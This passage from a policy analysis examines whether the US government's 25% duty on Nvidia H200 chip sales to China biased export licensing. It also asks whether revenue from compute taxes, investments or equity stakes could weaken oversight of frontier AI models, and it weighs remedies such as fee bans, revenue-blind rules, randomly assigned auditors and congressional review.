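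The request is evidence against two of the ways revenue might influence decisions. BIS has to ask Congress for its money, so it has no fee income to protect by pleasing the companies. It is also asking for more enforcement officers, which hardly suggests that revenue has drawn staff away from inspections. Kessler may not get the officers, and until he does, BIS will struggle to check the promises sellers make about their Chinese customers. That weakness comes from the agency's budget and would exist even without the duty.

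Nvidia says in its quarterly filing that it could not pass any of the duty on to its customers and does not expect to. If the filing is right, the revenue comes mostly from Nvidia's shareholders and does little to compensate Americans for the risk of the sales.

### Signs that the money mattered

President Trump has been more open about wanting the money than any politician in the drug, patent or oil cases, where researchers had to infer a financial motive from patterns in the decisions. He said Huang should pay the country for the H20, and by Huang's account, Trump opened the bargaining over the H200 at 50%.

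Trump's announcement also reversed a policy of presumed denial. Five weeks after he announced the sales and the price, BIS published the rule that put the reversal into effect, so its officials were writing conditions for a decision the president had already made. However, the reversal could also be explained by the H200's age. Nvidia had moved on to its Blackwell chips by then and has since started shipping their successor, Vera Rubin, so an H200 gives a Chinese buyer less of an advantage than it did when the controls began.

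The clearest sign that revenue may have influenced decisions is the route the chips must take. Officials apply the easier review standard only if an H200 passes through the United States, where the government can collect its 25%. The buyer and the military risk would be the same if the chip were sold directly from Taiwan. BIS has not explained why the chips must be tested in America. Revenue therefore seems to have shaped the terms for considering licences, even if it never affected a decision on a particular buyer.

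The H20 sales are the nearest thing to a test of whether the government would have refused sales without the money. Nvidia refused to pay the expected 15% and still shipped a small number of chips, which officials would probably have stopped if payment had been essential. The test is weak because the sums were small and the government may have hoped to collect later, but it suggests that Trump also had other reasons for wanting the sales to go ahead.

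### Other reasons to approve the sales

The trade truce with China may explain the change on the H200. The change followed a summit between Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, and AsiaOne describes the licensing deal as one that Washington and Beijing negotiated. On that explanation, chip sales were a concession to China in a wider bargain, and the duty was extra revenue for the Treasury.

The government's record on enforcement supports this explanation. By July 2026 BIS had gone eight months without adding to its Entity List, the list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. It had also suspended for a year a rule that would have extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The suspension was part of the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in the autumn of 2025. The freeze on new listings began in November 2025,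 weeks before Trump announced the 25% charge, so the charge can't have caused it.

Lawmakers from both parties also questioned BIS guidance from 31 May that appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. The government earns no duty on smuggled Blackwells, so if it cared mainly about duty, it would want to cut off that supply so that Chinese companies had to buy taxed H200s instead.

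Trump also cited the truce to explain slow enforcement against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Commerce and Justice Departments replied that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and later checked Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police.

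Revenue could still weaken enforcement. Putting Tencent on the Entity List would endanger the duty on 150,000 chips, and officials would know that. So far, though, the government has been lenient mostly towards companies and chips that bring in no duty.

Huang spent months lobbying the administration to allow sales of the H200. If his lobbying changed the policy, that points more to regulatory capture than to revenue bias. The two are hard to separate here, though, because Nvidia could offer a share of the sales, and Huang bargained over the percentage as well as the permission. The lobbying and the money may have worked together, with Huang supplying the arguments and the 25% share letting Trump present the result as a win for taxpayers.

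**Keeping China on American chips.** Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes a podcast interview in which Huang argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". The idea is that Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia chips will build on Nvidia's software and give less business to Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. Beijing seems to believe this too, because it has restricted imports for fear of depending on American technology.

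But Beijing's response also weakens the argument. The Chinese government reportedly wanted companies to use their H200s for training AI models and to prefer Chinese processors for inference, which means running trained models. If it succeeds, China will get American chips for the work its own chips do worst, and Chinese chipmakers will keep much of the remaining market. The United States would then bear the security risk without making China much more dependent on American chips. This is a reason to doubt the policy, but officials could have sincerely believed Huang's argument, and anyone who did would have approved the sales even without the duty.

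### Revenue the government passed up

If revenue had dominated the decisions, officials would have approved far more chips. The 2.5 million chips that BIS had not approved by May would have brought the Treasury about $15.8 billion at a price of $25,000 each. For any chip they refused, officials gave up $6,250 in revenue, so they must have judged that the net harm of the sale outweighed whatever value they placed on that money. Some of the requests may have been unrealistic, and Beijing would have blocked many of the deliveries anyway, so the government actually gave up less than $15.8 billion.

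The ban on Blackwell chips is better evidence, because the president made the decision and the money was on offer. Huang testified that Nvidia would comply if the government asked for 25% of Blackwell sales, and Blackwell chips are much more valuable than H200s. On the unofficial market in mainland China, sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server in late October and more than 6 million for a server with eight H200s. The government still bars direct Blackwell exports to China, so security, or the political damage of appearing to sell it, outweighed a larger payment.

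The government also hasn't extended the charge to weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. A quarter of that would be almost $9 billion, more than the highest estimate in the table. The government has not withheld these cards to make Nvidia pay, which Gresser feared it might do with safe products.

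In November the government tightened its controls on remote access to AI chips, from which it earns no revenue. Until then, Chinese companies could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia that they could not buy. The rule now requires a licence if the seller knows that a data centre will use the chips to give Chinese companies computing power above a set threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies to linked data centres that work as a unit, so an operator can't stay under it by spreading a customer's work across them. Data centres that already provide this much computing power have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

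The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The rule loosened other controls, at least on paper, by formally withdrawing most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had already stopped enforcing.

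BIS took the unusual step of saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which suggests that Commerce either did not want the rule or did not want the blame for it. The Treasury receives the chip duty, and Bessent had talked in 2025 about expanding the H20 deal to other industries. If a desire for revenue had determined the Treasury's view of chip sales, its officials probably would not have written a stricter rule.

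The administration badly needed to look tough when it announced the rule. Huang had resigned the week before, amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. Bessent was criticising Commerce in public, and the House had already passed a bill to cover remote access. Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi, on the day of the announcement. Given these other pressures, the rule is weak evidence of how officials weigh revenue when they face little public scrutiny.

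The rule also did not require the government to give up any duty. A Chinese company that rents Blackwells in Malaysia has less need of taxed H200s, so closing off the rentals could have raised revenue. Revenue was probably not the motive, because Beijing was holding up H200 imports and Nvidia announced the next day that it had stopped shipping them. But the rule is still weaker evidence than the Blackwell ban, because the government turned down money when it banned Blackwells.

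### What would settle it

The evidence that revenue affected decisions is strongest for political leaders. Trump wanted the income, and his administration built the licensing route to collect it. There is no good evidence that this led BIS to approve a buyer it would otherwise have refused, and the Blackwell ban shows that potential revenue does not always decide the outcome. The trade truce explains more of the record than revenue does, because it also accounts for leniency that brought in no money.

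Researchers could learn much more from a full list of applications that gave the chip, the buyer, the number requested, the dates and the outcome. They could then check whether officials favoured chips subject to the duty over comparable exempt chips, and large orders over small ones. The comparison by size would need more care, because the biggest buyers are also well-known companies that officials may trust more.

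The most useful additional evidence would be the positions that the Defense, State and Energy Departments took on each application. Commerce may occasionally overrule them on any product, but if it did so much more often for chips subject to the duty than for other products going to buyers of similar risk, that would be strong evidence of revenue bias. Customs records of the duty collected would show how much money was at stake and whether the chips in Hong Kong ever passed through the United States.

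Documents and testimony could help show whether revenue motivated the decisions. A memo that estimated the revenue from a licence before officials decided on it would be strong evidence that it did. Huang and Lutnick have agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee, and senators could ask whether Trump would have allowed the H200 sales if Nvidia had refused to pay, as it did with the H20.

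Nvidia's decision to stop shipping is another test. At October's rate, the government loses up to $600 million a quarter from the halt. Officials who merely tolerate the sales should be content to let them lapse, but a government that has come to want the revenue would probably press Nvidia to resume shipping or let it sell a more valuable chip.

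## Would the same conflict reach the oversight of AI systems themselves?

For now, the conflict concerns exports. The chip duty gives the US government no direct reason to be lenient with AI models built at home, because it exempts most of the chips that go into American data centres. If the Commerce Department blocked a new OpenAI model, the Treasury would lose no duty revenue.

That could change without a vote in Congress, since the exemption is part of a presidential proclamation and a president who wanted more money could narrow it. The government is also taking a larger role in judging models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Trump administration already in effect requires approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a White House group called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.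 Three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

### Which safety measures would cost the government money

Suppose a government taxes rented compute at 10%, and a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each. Over 90 days, the developer pays $432 million for 216 million chip-hours, and the government collects $43.2 million.

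If the government then blocks the model's release, it keeps the tax on the training. Blocking one model costs it little revenue, because it loses only the tax on the compute that customers would have used to run that model, and many of them would use an older model or a competitor's instead.

Limits on a whole industry would cost the government more. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop a model, and compute is one of the main inputs. If a limit halved the compute in the example, the government would lose $21.6 million every 90 days, and competitors under the same limit could not make up the difference. If the government paused all training, it would lose the full $43.2 million from each such developer, unless the developers used the idle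 chips to serve customers.

A government that taxed compute would therefore lose the most revenue from measures against the broadest danger, that all the leading developers are moving too fast. It would lose little from measures against a single reckless company, and would gain a little from more testing, because tests use compute.

With a charge on each chip, like the present duty, the government would instead collect once, when the chip arrives. A short pause in training would cost it nothing on chips that developers already own, but it would lose revenue if they stopped ordering more. It would therefore have more reason to resist a lasting limit on growth than a three-month pause.

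The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Under an hourly tax on compute, the government would lose revenue whenever officials told a developer to throttle a widely used system, which could make them less willing to do so.

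### Investment in exchange for chips

In March 2026 Commerce officials were working on a much wider licensing system. They had drafted a rule requiring companies to get permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). For large purchases, reportedly 200,000 chips or more, officials were also considering requiring foreign nations to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees, according to Alper and Nellis's *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*.

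The "or" matters because, if buyers could choose, the riskiest would have the most reason to invest instead of giving a security guarantee. A guarantee such as letting inspectors in is a much greater burden for a buyer that plans to pass chips on than for one with nothing to hide. An investment costs both buyers about the same, and may even make a profit. The final rule might have required both a guarantee and an investment, or left the choice to American officials. Neither version took effect, because Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) quotes no reason for the withdrawal, only an official's description of the discussions as preliminary.

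The United States had already accepted investment pledges from Gulf states alongside chip deals. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home. At the same time, the two governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, so the pledge could mean another five gigawatts in the United States. That November, the Commerce Department approved exports equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips each to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one.

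Foreign investment in American data centres has some security value. American officials can inspect a data centre in Texas far more easily than one in Abu Dhabi, and a foreign government with billions of dollars in American buildings has more to lose if it breaks its promises. The Treasury also gets no cash at the time of approval, because the money goes to builders, power companies and landowners. But the investment still depends on approval, and officials negotiate the terms with one government at a time, so they can accept weaker security conditions in return for larger investments.

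These deals could extend the conflict from the oversight of exports to the oversight of AI models. Investors in an American data centre need customers, and the largest customers are AI developers. If the regulator limited training, some of the new data centres would stand half empty, and the foreign governments that paid for them and the towns that expected jobs would complain to the president. The government would face this pressure even if it never charged for compute.

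### When the government owns shares

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of almost 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it in grants that Congress had already approved but the government had not yet paid. The Commerce Department holds the shares. The government agreed not to take a board seat and, with limited exceptions, to vote with Intel's board.

Shares tie a government to a company more broadly than a licence fee does, because their price reflects everything investors expect the company to earn. If new AI safety rules cut Intel's share price by 10%, the government's stake would lose $890 million, based on the price it paid. That is slightly more than the most it could have collected in duty on Nvidia's reported China sales up to October. The loss would be on paper, and a fall that large is unlikely because Intel depends much less on frontier AI than Nvidia does.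 But the department that holds the shares would also house the new regulator.

A stake in an AI developer would be a much bigger problem. Suppose the government owned 10% of a developer worth $500 billion, and blocking the company's main new model cut that value by 5%. The government's stake would lose $2.5 billion in value, more than 50 times the tax on 90 days of training in the earlier example. Officials negotiate such stakes with one company, so the government would also have a reason to favour that developer over its competitors, for example by reviewing the competitors' models more strictly.

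A government with shares in an AI developer would have a financial reason to stop a model that might cause a ruinous accident or destroy the developer's reputation, much as a government with oil royalties wants to avoid blowouts. It would have less financial reason to worry about harm that nobody could trace to the company, or about a race in which every developer neglects the same precautions.

### Taxing compute

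The government already earns money from AI through ordinary taxes, but this creates much less of a conflict. Suppose a company spends $100 million on either compute or advertising, and the seller makes a $20 million profit either way. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, the government collects $4.2 million in both cases. A special 10% tax on compute would bring in another $10 million, but only if the company buys compute. A government with such a tax loses money when regulation moves spending away from compute, even if the economy as a whole does just as well.

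Ordinary taxes can also give a government a stake in AI companies, because those companies may be more profitable than whatever would replace them. California, which taxes the pay and share gains of many AI employees, has a much larger stake in the industry than most states. It is also one of three states that have passed laws on the oversight of frontier AI, along with New York and Illinois, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

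People usually argue for a special tax on AI as a way to share its gains. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that governments might take perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn each time people use their models, to help those who lose their jobs. Such a tax would fall on the use of models, not training, so a government would lose revenue immediately if it blocked a popular model, while a pause in training would not reduce its revenue at first.

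A compute tax could also serve safety by making large training runs more expensive. Governments tax cigarettes for a similar reason and have come to rely on the income. A legislature would normally set one rate for everyone, which leaves less room for bargaining than the Nvidia deal did. The money would go to the general budget, so the president and Congress would depend on it, but reviewers would not. If the revenue paid for benefits for displaced workers, the government would find a pause in AI development hard to afford, and voters who received the benefits might oppose one too.

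### Who would pay the regulators

In the proposals for new AI regulators, companies would pay for some of the oversight and taxpayers for the rest. The table shows the payments that are clear enough to classify. Its terms for the FRONTIER Act come from the version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, which Trahan has since revised.

| Payment | Who receives it | What triggers it | Who sets the terms |
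|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act registration fee | A new AI security office in Commerce | Being a large developer | The office, up to the cost of registration |
| FRONTIER Act yearly audit | A private auditor | Being a large developer | The developer and the auditor |
| FRONTIER Act continuing assessment | A private evaluator with a government licence | Being a very large developer | The developer and the evaluator, under Commerce rules |
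| New York's AI office | The state's financial regulator | Probably being a large developer | Probably the regulator |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI | A yearly vote in Congress | Congress |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Such a developer would pay an annual registration fee regardless of officials' opinion of its models, and would still owe it if the Commerce Secretary suspended one of them. This is a genuine user fee, and officials would gain nothing by approving more models.

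The fee would pay for very little, because it only has to cover the cost of registering developers, which mostly means keeping a list of who they are and who owns them. The new office would need money from Congress for its other duties of reading incident reports, licensing evaluators and preparing emergency orders. The financial conflict would be small, but the office could face the kind of staff shortages that weakened the offshore oil regulator.

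New York's RAISE Act placed the state's AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which covers its running costs by charging the banks and insurers it supervises. The office will probably divide its costs among AI developers in the same way. It would then depend on a small industry for its budget, but no single review would affect how much it received. The RAISE Act seems more likely to survive than it did in the summer. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state requirements on frontier AI audits, transparency and incident reports. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

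The timing of a fee would matter most under the MONITOR Act, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A fee due on application would work like the one drug companies pay. If the fee were due on approval, the regulator could face the same temptation as the patent office. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise a regulator with the power to issue fines and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, but they do not mention its budget.

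Fines are the only income that would grow with stricter oversight. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer that defied an emergency order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. Large fines could make a government keener to look for violations, but could also make it prefer a fine to a suspension, as with export licences.

### An evaluator with one or two customers

Outside evaluators would do most of the technical work under the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator, which would report at least every six months. The developer would choose the evaluator and pay it, so evaluators would depend on the AI industry for income even though they would have to show that they were independent of it to get a licence.

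The small number of customers makes this worse. There are roughly five frontier developers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If three evaluators split five clients that paid equal fees, losing one client would cut an evaluator's income from these assessments by at least a third. Washington Mutual paid less than half that share of its supervisor's budget, and the supervisor was still slow to act against it.

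The bill would address part of the problem by barring a developer from making the yearly auditor's pay depend on the result, and barring either from having a financial interest in the other. The section on continuing assessments doesn't ban payment by result, although Commerce would have to write rules on evaluators' conflicts of interest, and Congress's auditors would report each year on how independent the evaluators were. Even a flat fee would leave the main pressure in place, because the developer could hire someone else the next year.

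Other provisions would help. The evaluator would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold it. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Boeing's delegated staff, by contrast, had to try to settle problems inside their own unit first. An evaluator could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give evaluators a strong reason to put their concerns in writing.

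On the other hand, licensed evaluators would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few firms might take the work without that protection, since a single disaster could bankrupt them, but immunity also removes one reason to be careful. Evaluators could also be too optimistic, because they would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh them, and the developer paying them would be eager to supply estimates of those benefits.

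Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release or internal use. Developers could not dismiss them, which makes this a clear improvement on evaluators the developers hire themselves. But after a year there, they might come to share the company's outlook. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

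### The case for charging developers

Any of these regulators would need people who understand frontier models, and developers pay those people very well. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a testing requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. A legislature that funds this work from ordinary budgets may not provide enough money.

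The largest figure so far is in the Great American AI Act, the earlier draft from which Obernolte and Trahan took the FRONTIER Act. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would pay about 555 people at the $15,000 a month assumed earlier for a licensing official. It would pay 200 specialists at $500,000 a year each, with nothing left for computers. Congress would also still have to provide the money each year, because authorisation only permits the spending.

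Developers could easily cover a levy of $100 million a year. By the FRONTIER Act's definition, five very large developers would together spend at least $50 billion on AI over three years, or about $16.7 billion a year, and the levy would be 0.6% of that. If the government used the levy to run the tests itself, developers would still pay but would no longer choose who judged them. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government-run assessment could be faster and more independent while there are so few developers to assess.

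The levy's total would have to be fixed independently of how much compute developers used. If the levy were 0.6% of AI spending, a regulator that halved the industry's spending would halve its own budget. With a fixed total, the regulator would collect $100 million either way.

Even a fixed levy would give five companies considerable influence. Hundreds of drug companies share the cost of the FDA's reviews, yet they still bargain with the agency over its deadlines every five years. The five AI developers would each pay about $20 million a year towards their regulator, and all would want quick answers, because a model that waits six months for review may be out of date when it is released. The drug studies suggest that promising fast reviews could do more harm than the payments themselves.

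## Which rules keep the money away from the licensing decision?

The simplest remedy is to ban licence fees, as Congress did for export licences in ECRA in 2018. A ban keeps fee income out of the agency's budget, so officials don't depend on applicants for money. It worked inside BIS, but the White House still collected its 25% under a tariff law.

### Banning fees, or charging only for applications

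Congress could close this gap by banning any payment to the government, under any law, that depends on whether an exporter gets a licence. A company could still promise to build a factory in return for a licence, so the ban would have to cover investments too. But a wider ban would be more likely to block reasonable conditions, such as making a seller pay for security at the buyer's data centre.

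A fee on every application would bring in some money without rewarding approval. At the review cost assumed earlier, BIS could charge $150,000 for an application to sell 10,000 chips, or 0.075% of the $200 million order, and keep the fee whether or not it approved the sale. Congress would have to amend ECRA to allow this, and could limit the fee to data centre chips to spare small exporters.

The evidence for charging this way is suggestive. The patent office, which earned more from applications it granted, favoured the applicants who paid most. Olson found little link between the FDA's fees and drug safety once she accounted for review speed. But the two agencies do very different work, and the FDA has since started raising most of its fee income from drugs it has already approved.

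### Where the money goes and who collects it

If the income goes to the general treasury, a licensing agency cannot enlarge its own budget by approving more applications. The best evidence comes from the US patent office, whose bias towards higher-paying applicants was weaker while Congress was diverting some of its fees.

The agency also needs a guaranteed budget, or it may end up like the offshore oil regulator, which brought in billions and had too few inspectors. Congress could fund BIS for several years at a time and raise the amount as the number of licensed chips grows. That would also help keep staff from being diverted to work that brings in money and make the agency less reliant on sellers for information. A later Congress could still cut the budget.

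Separating collection from review should keep reviewers from seeing themselves as fundraisers. It does little to change their superiors' interest in the money, and breaking up the oil regulator hardly changed how its staff worked. In the chip arrangement, customs officers collect the duty and BIS reviews the licences. But the Commerce Secretary oversees BIS and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, can also exempt additional domestic uses from the duty. Moving that exemption power to another department would separate collection from review more completely.

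### Deadlines that the payers do not negotiate

Drug companies bargain with the FDA over fees and review times in the same talks, so the agency risks its funding if it asks for more time. Congress could instead set the fee first and decide the deadlines separately, after hearing publicly from the companies and everyone else. Officials should also be able to pause the deadline when an application lacks information.

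The case for setting review deadlines without the companies that pay the fees rests on Carpenter and colleagues' finding that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems. Nobody has tested whether deadlines set this way would be safer. Companies could still lobby Congress for short deadlines, and Cohen and colleagues found that officials rush in December even when no deadline is near.

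### Forbidding officials to count revenue

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies in the United States, has a conflict much like the one over chips. It auctions many licences, and the government receives the winning bids only if the FCC offers the frequencies for sale. The U.S. Code's *Application for license* requires the FCC to decide whether granting an application serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity".

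Congress added a limit in 47 U.S.C. 309(j)(7). When the FCC decides whether to give a band of frequencies to a use it licenses by auction, it may not base its finding of public interest on the revenue it expects. Suppose a band would fetch $10 billion from mobile phone companies and nothing if the FCC left it open for Wi-Fi. The FCC has to compare the two uses as if the $10 billion did not exist. For some other auction rules, such as those on how winners pay, the FCC may consider expected revenue but may not make it the only or main basis.

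A rule against considering revenue in licensing decisions sets w, the weight on revenue in the earlier formula, to zero. A chip sale with a benefit of 100, an expected harm of 120 and revenue of 50 would then fail, even if the government wanted the revenue. Unlike a ban on fees, this rule lets the government keep the income, and it applies to senior officials as well as reviewers.

A rule against basing licensing decisions on revenue is hard to enforce because motives are hard to prove. Ranger, a company that had applied for a cellular licence years earlier, objected when the FCC let new applicants compete for it, arguing that the agency's real purpose was to raise federal revenue. The D.C. Circuit (2003), a federal appeals court, rejected the company's arguments. More bidders usually mean a higher price, but an agency might also want them solely to find the best operator, so the decision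 doesn't reveal the motive.

A chip case would be even harder. The limit also binds only the FCC, not Congress. Congress had opened the way for new applicants in the Balanced Budget Act of 1997, a law meant to shrink the deficit.

Congress could make the rule easier to enforce for chips by requiring officials to record their estimates of benefit and harm before anyone calculates the duty, and by barring revenue estimates from the licence file. An inspector could then check the file without guessing what officials were thinking.

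### Auditors the polluter cannot choose

Officials who ignore revenue can still make a bad decision if they rely on information from someone the seller chose and paid. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court has required certain heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably never took the readings.

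Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was the 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit audits. They randomly placed 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. For the 233 plants:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
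- a central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later;
- in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old rules. At those plants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles from boilers, auditors reported 7% of readings over the limit, while the colleges found 59%.

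The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Average emissions from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual variation between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors.

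Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as one package, so they could not measure the separate effects of random assignment and central payment. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, without repeat visits a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report, and without random assignment an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. The researchers also raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment did not test a fund that the plants paid for. Gujarat's regulator was also willing to punish plants, and had cut off water or power at about a tenth of them in the year before the study.

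BIS could apply the same idea to the American laboratories that test chips bound for China. It could choose the laboratory at random, pay it from a fund that every exporter pays into, and retest a fifth of the shipments. A laboratory that wrongly passed ten shipments would then have an 89% chance of being caught at least once. But the tests measure only how powerful the chips are. The larger risk is what the buyer does with them, and American inspectors cannot make surprise visits in China without Beijing's cooperation.

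### Review by Congress

The remedies so far do little about a president who wants the revenue. Congress has come closest to addressing that with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced ten days after President Trump announced the H200 sales. The bill would give Congress a chance to stop a sale, modeled on the review it has had over major arms sales since 1976. It does not mention the 25% duty.

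The committee's January 2026 version, described in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), sorts chips into two groups. For chips such as the H200, Commerce would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a licence, or 60 days during the summer recess, and Congress could block the sale by passing a joint resolution. For chips more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's top Blackwells, Commerce would have to refuse every licence. To stop companies from designing new products to fit under the limit, it would also have to refuse licences for many chips first sold after 1 January 2026, even if they were no stronger than the H200. The bill would cancel existing licences too, so the government could lose much of the $4.4 billion in duty on the chips approved by May, assuming a price of $20,000 per chip.

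As introduced, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require Commerce to give Congress the application, the buyer's name and the licence conditions. Commerce would also have to certify that the sale would not help a hostile state's military or leave American buyers short of chips, and include the analysis behind each certification. It would not have to disclose the expected duty or each department's position, the two facts that would best help Congress spot a revenue bias.

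Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales under the existing system, none of which blocked a sale. The president can veto a resolution, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. A president who wanted the duty could therefore approve a sale that most of Congress opposed.

Arms sales review has more effect before the formal notice. The State Department informally tells the committees about a planned sale, usually 20 to 40 days before that notice. If the chair or senior opposition member of a committee objects, the department "generally will not formally notify an arms transfer", according to a 2020 inspector general's report that Khawam quotes. This informal stage depends on custom, and the chip bill would not create one. Representative Darrell Issa suggested something similar, moving the review to the start of the application process to avoid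 delaying production.

The stricter alternative is a bill that Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced in August 2025, soon after the 15% deal. According to Congress.wiki, the bill would, with a few exceptions, bar any chip it covers from going to China unless Congress passed a resolution allowing that shipment. A president who wanted a sale approved could not use a veto to get it. But BIS expected about 100 more applications a year under its January rule, far more than Congress could examine, and sellers would have a strong reason to lobby for each vote.

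The committee approved Mast's bill on 21 January by 42 votes to 2, with Issa voting present. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, shared a post saying the bill "would restrict the President's ability" to set chip controls, and added, "Correct." Issa complained that the bill would turn Congress into a regulator, and that "Congress is not a good regulator".

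Sacks was right that the bill would limit the president, which is its purpose. His objection has some force if chip sales are part of a wider bargain. A president who promises H200s to Beijing in a trade truce has less to offer if Congress can cancel them, and he may have to act faster than a 30-day wait allows. But a negotiator can also cite a reluctant Congress as a reason to refuse a demand. The case for giving a president broad discretion is also weaker when the government earns money by approving sales.

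Some opponents go further and say the bill invades the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs. Khawam convincingly replies that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that presidents control exports because Congress passed laws letting them. In the defence act for fiscal year 1999, Congress moved control of commercial satellite exports from Commerce to the State Department because of similar worries about China. Courts have never struck down the arms sales review.

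The White House has already defeated one attempt to restrict chip sales. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. In 2025 Sacks led an effort to keep it out of the annual defence bill, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported. The Senate had passed it, but the final law left it out. Senator Jim Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against it, so review by Congress is also open to industry pressure.

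In July 2026, Senator Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Along the way, the ban on the most advanced chips fell from two years to 18 months (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed and that leaders of both chambers had already agreed. As of 4 December, the leaders had not released the final text, and the act was not yet law.

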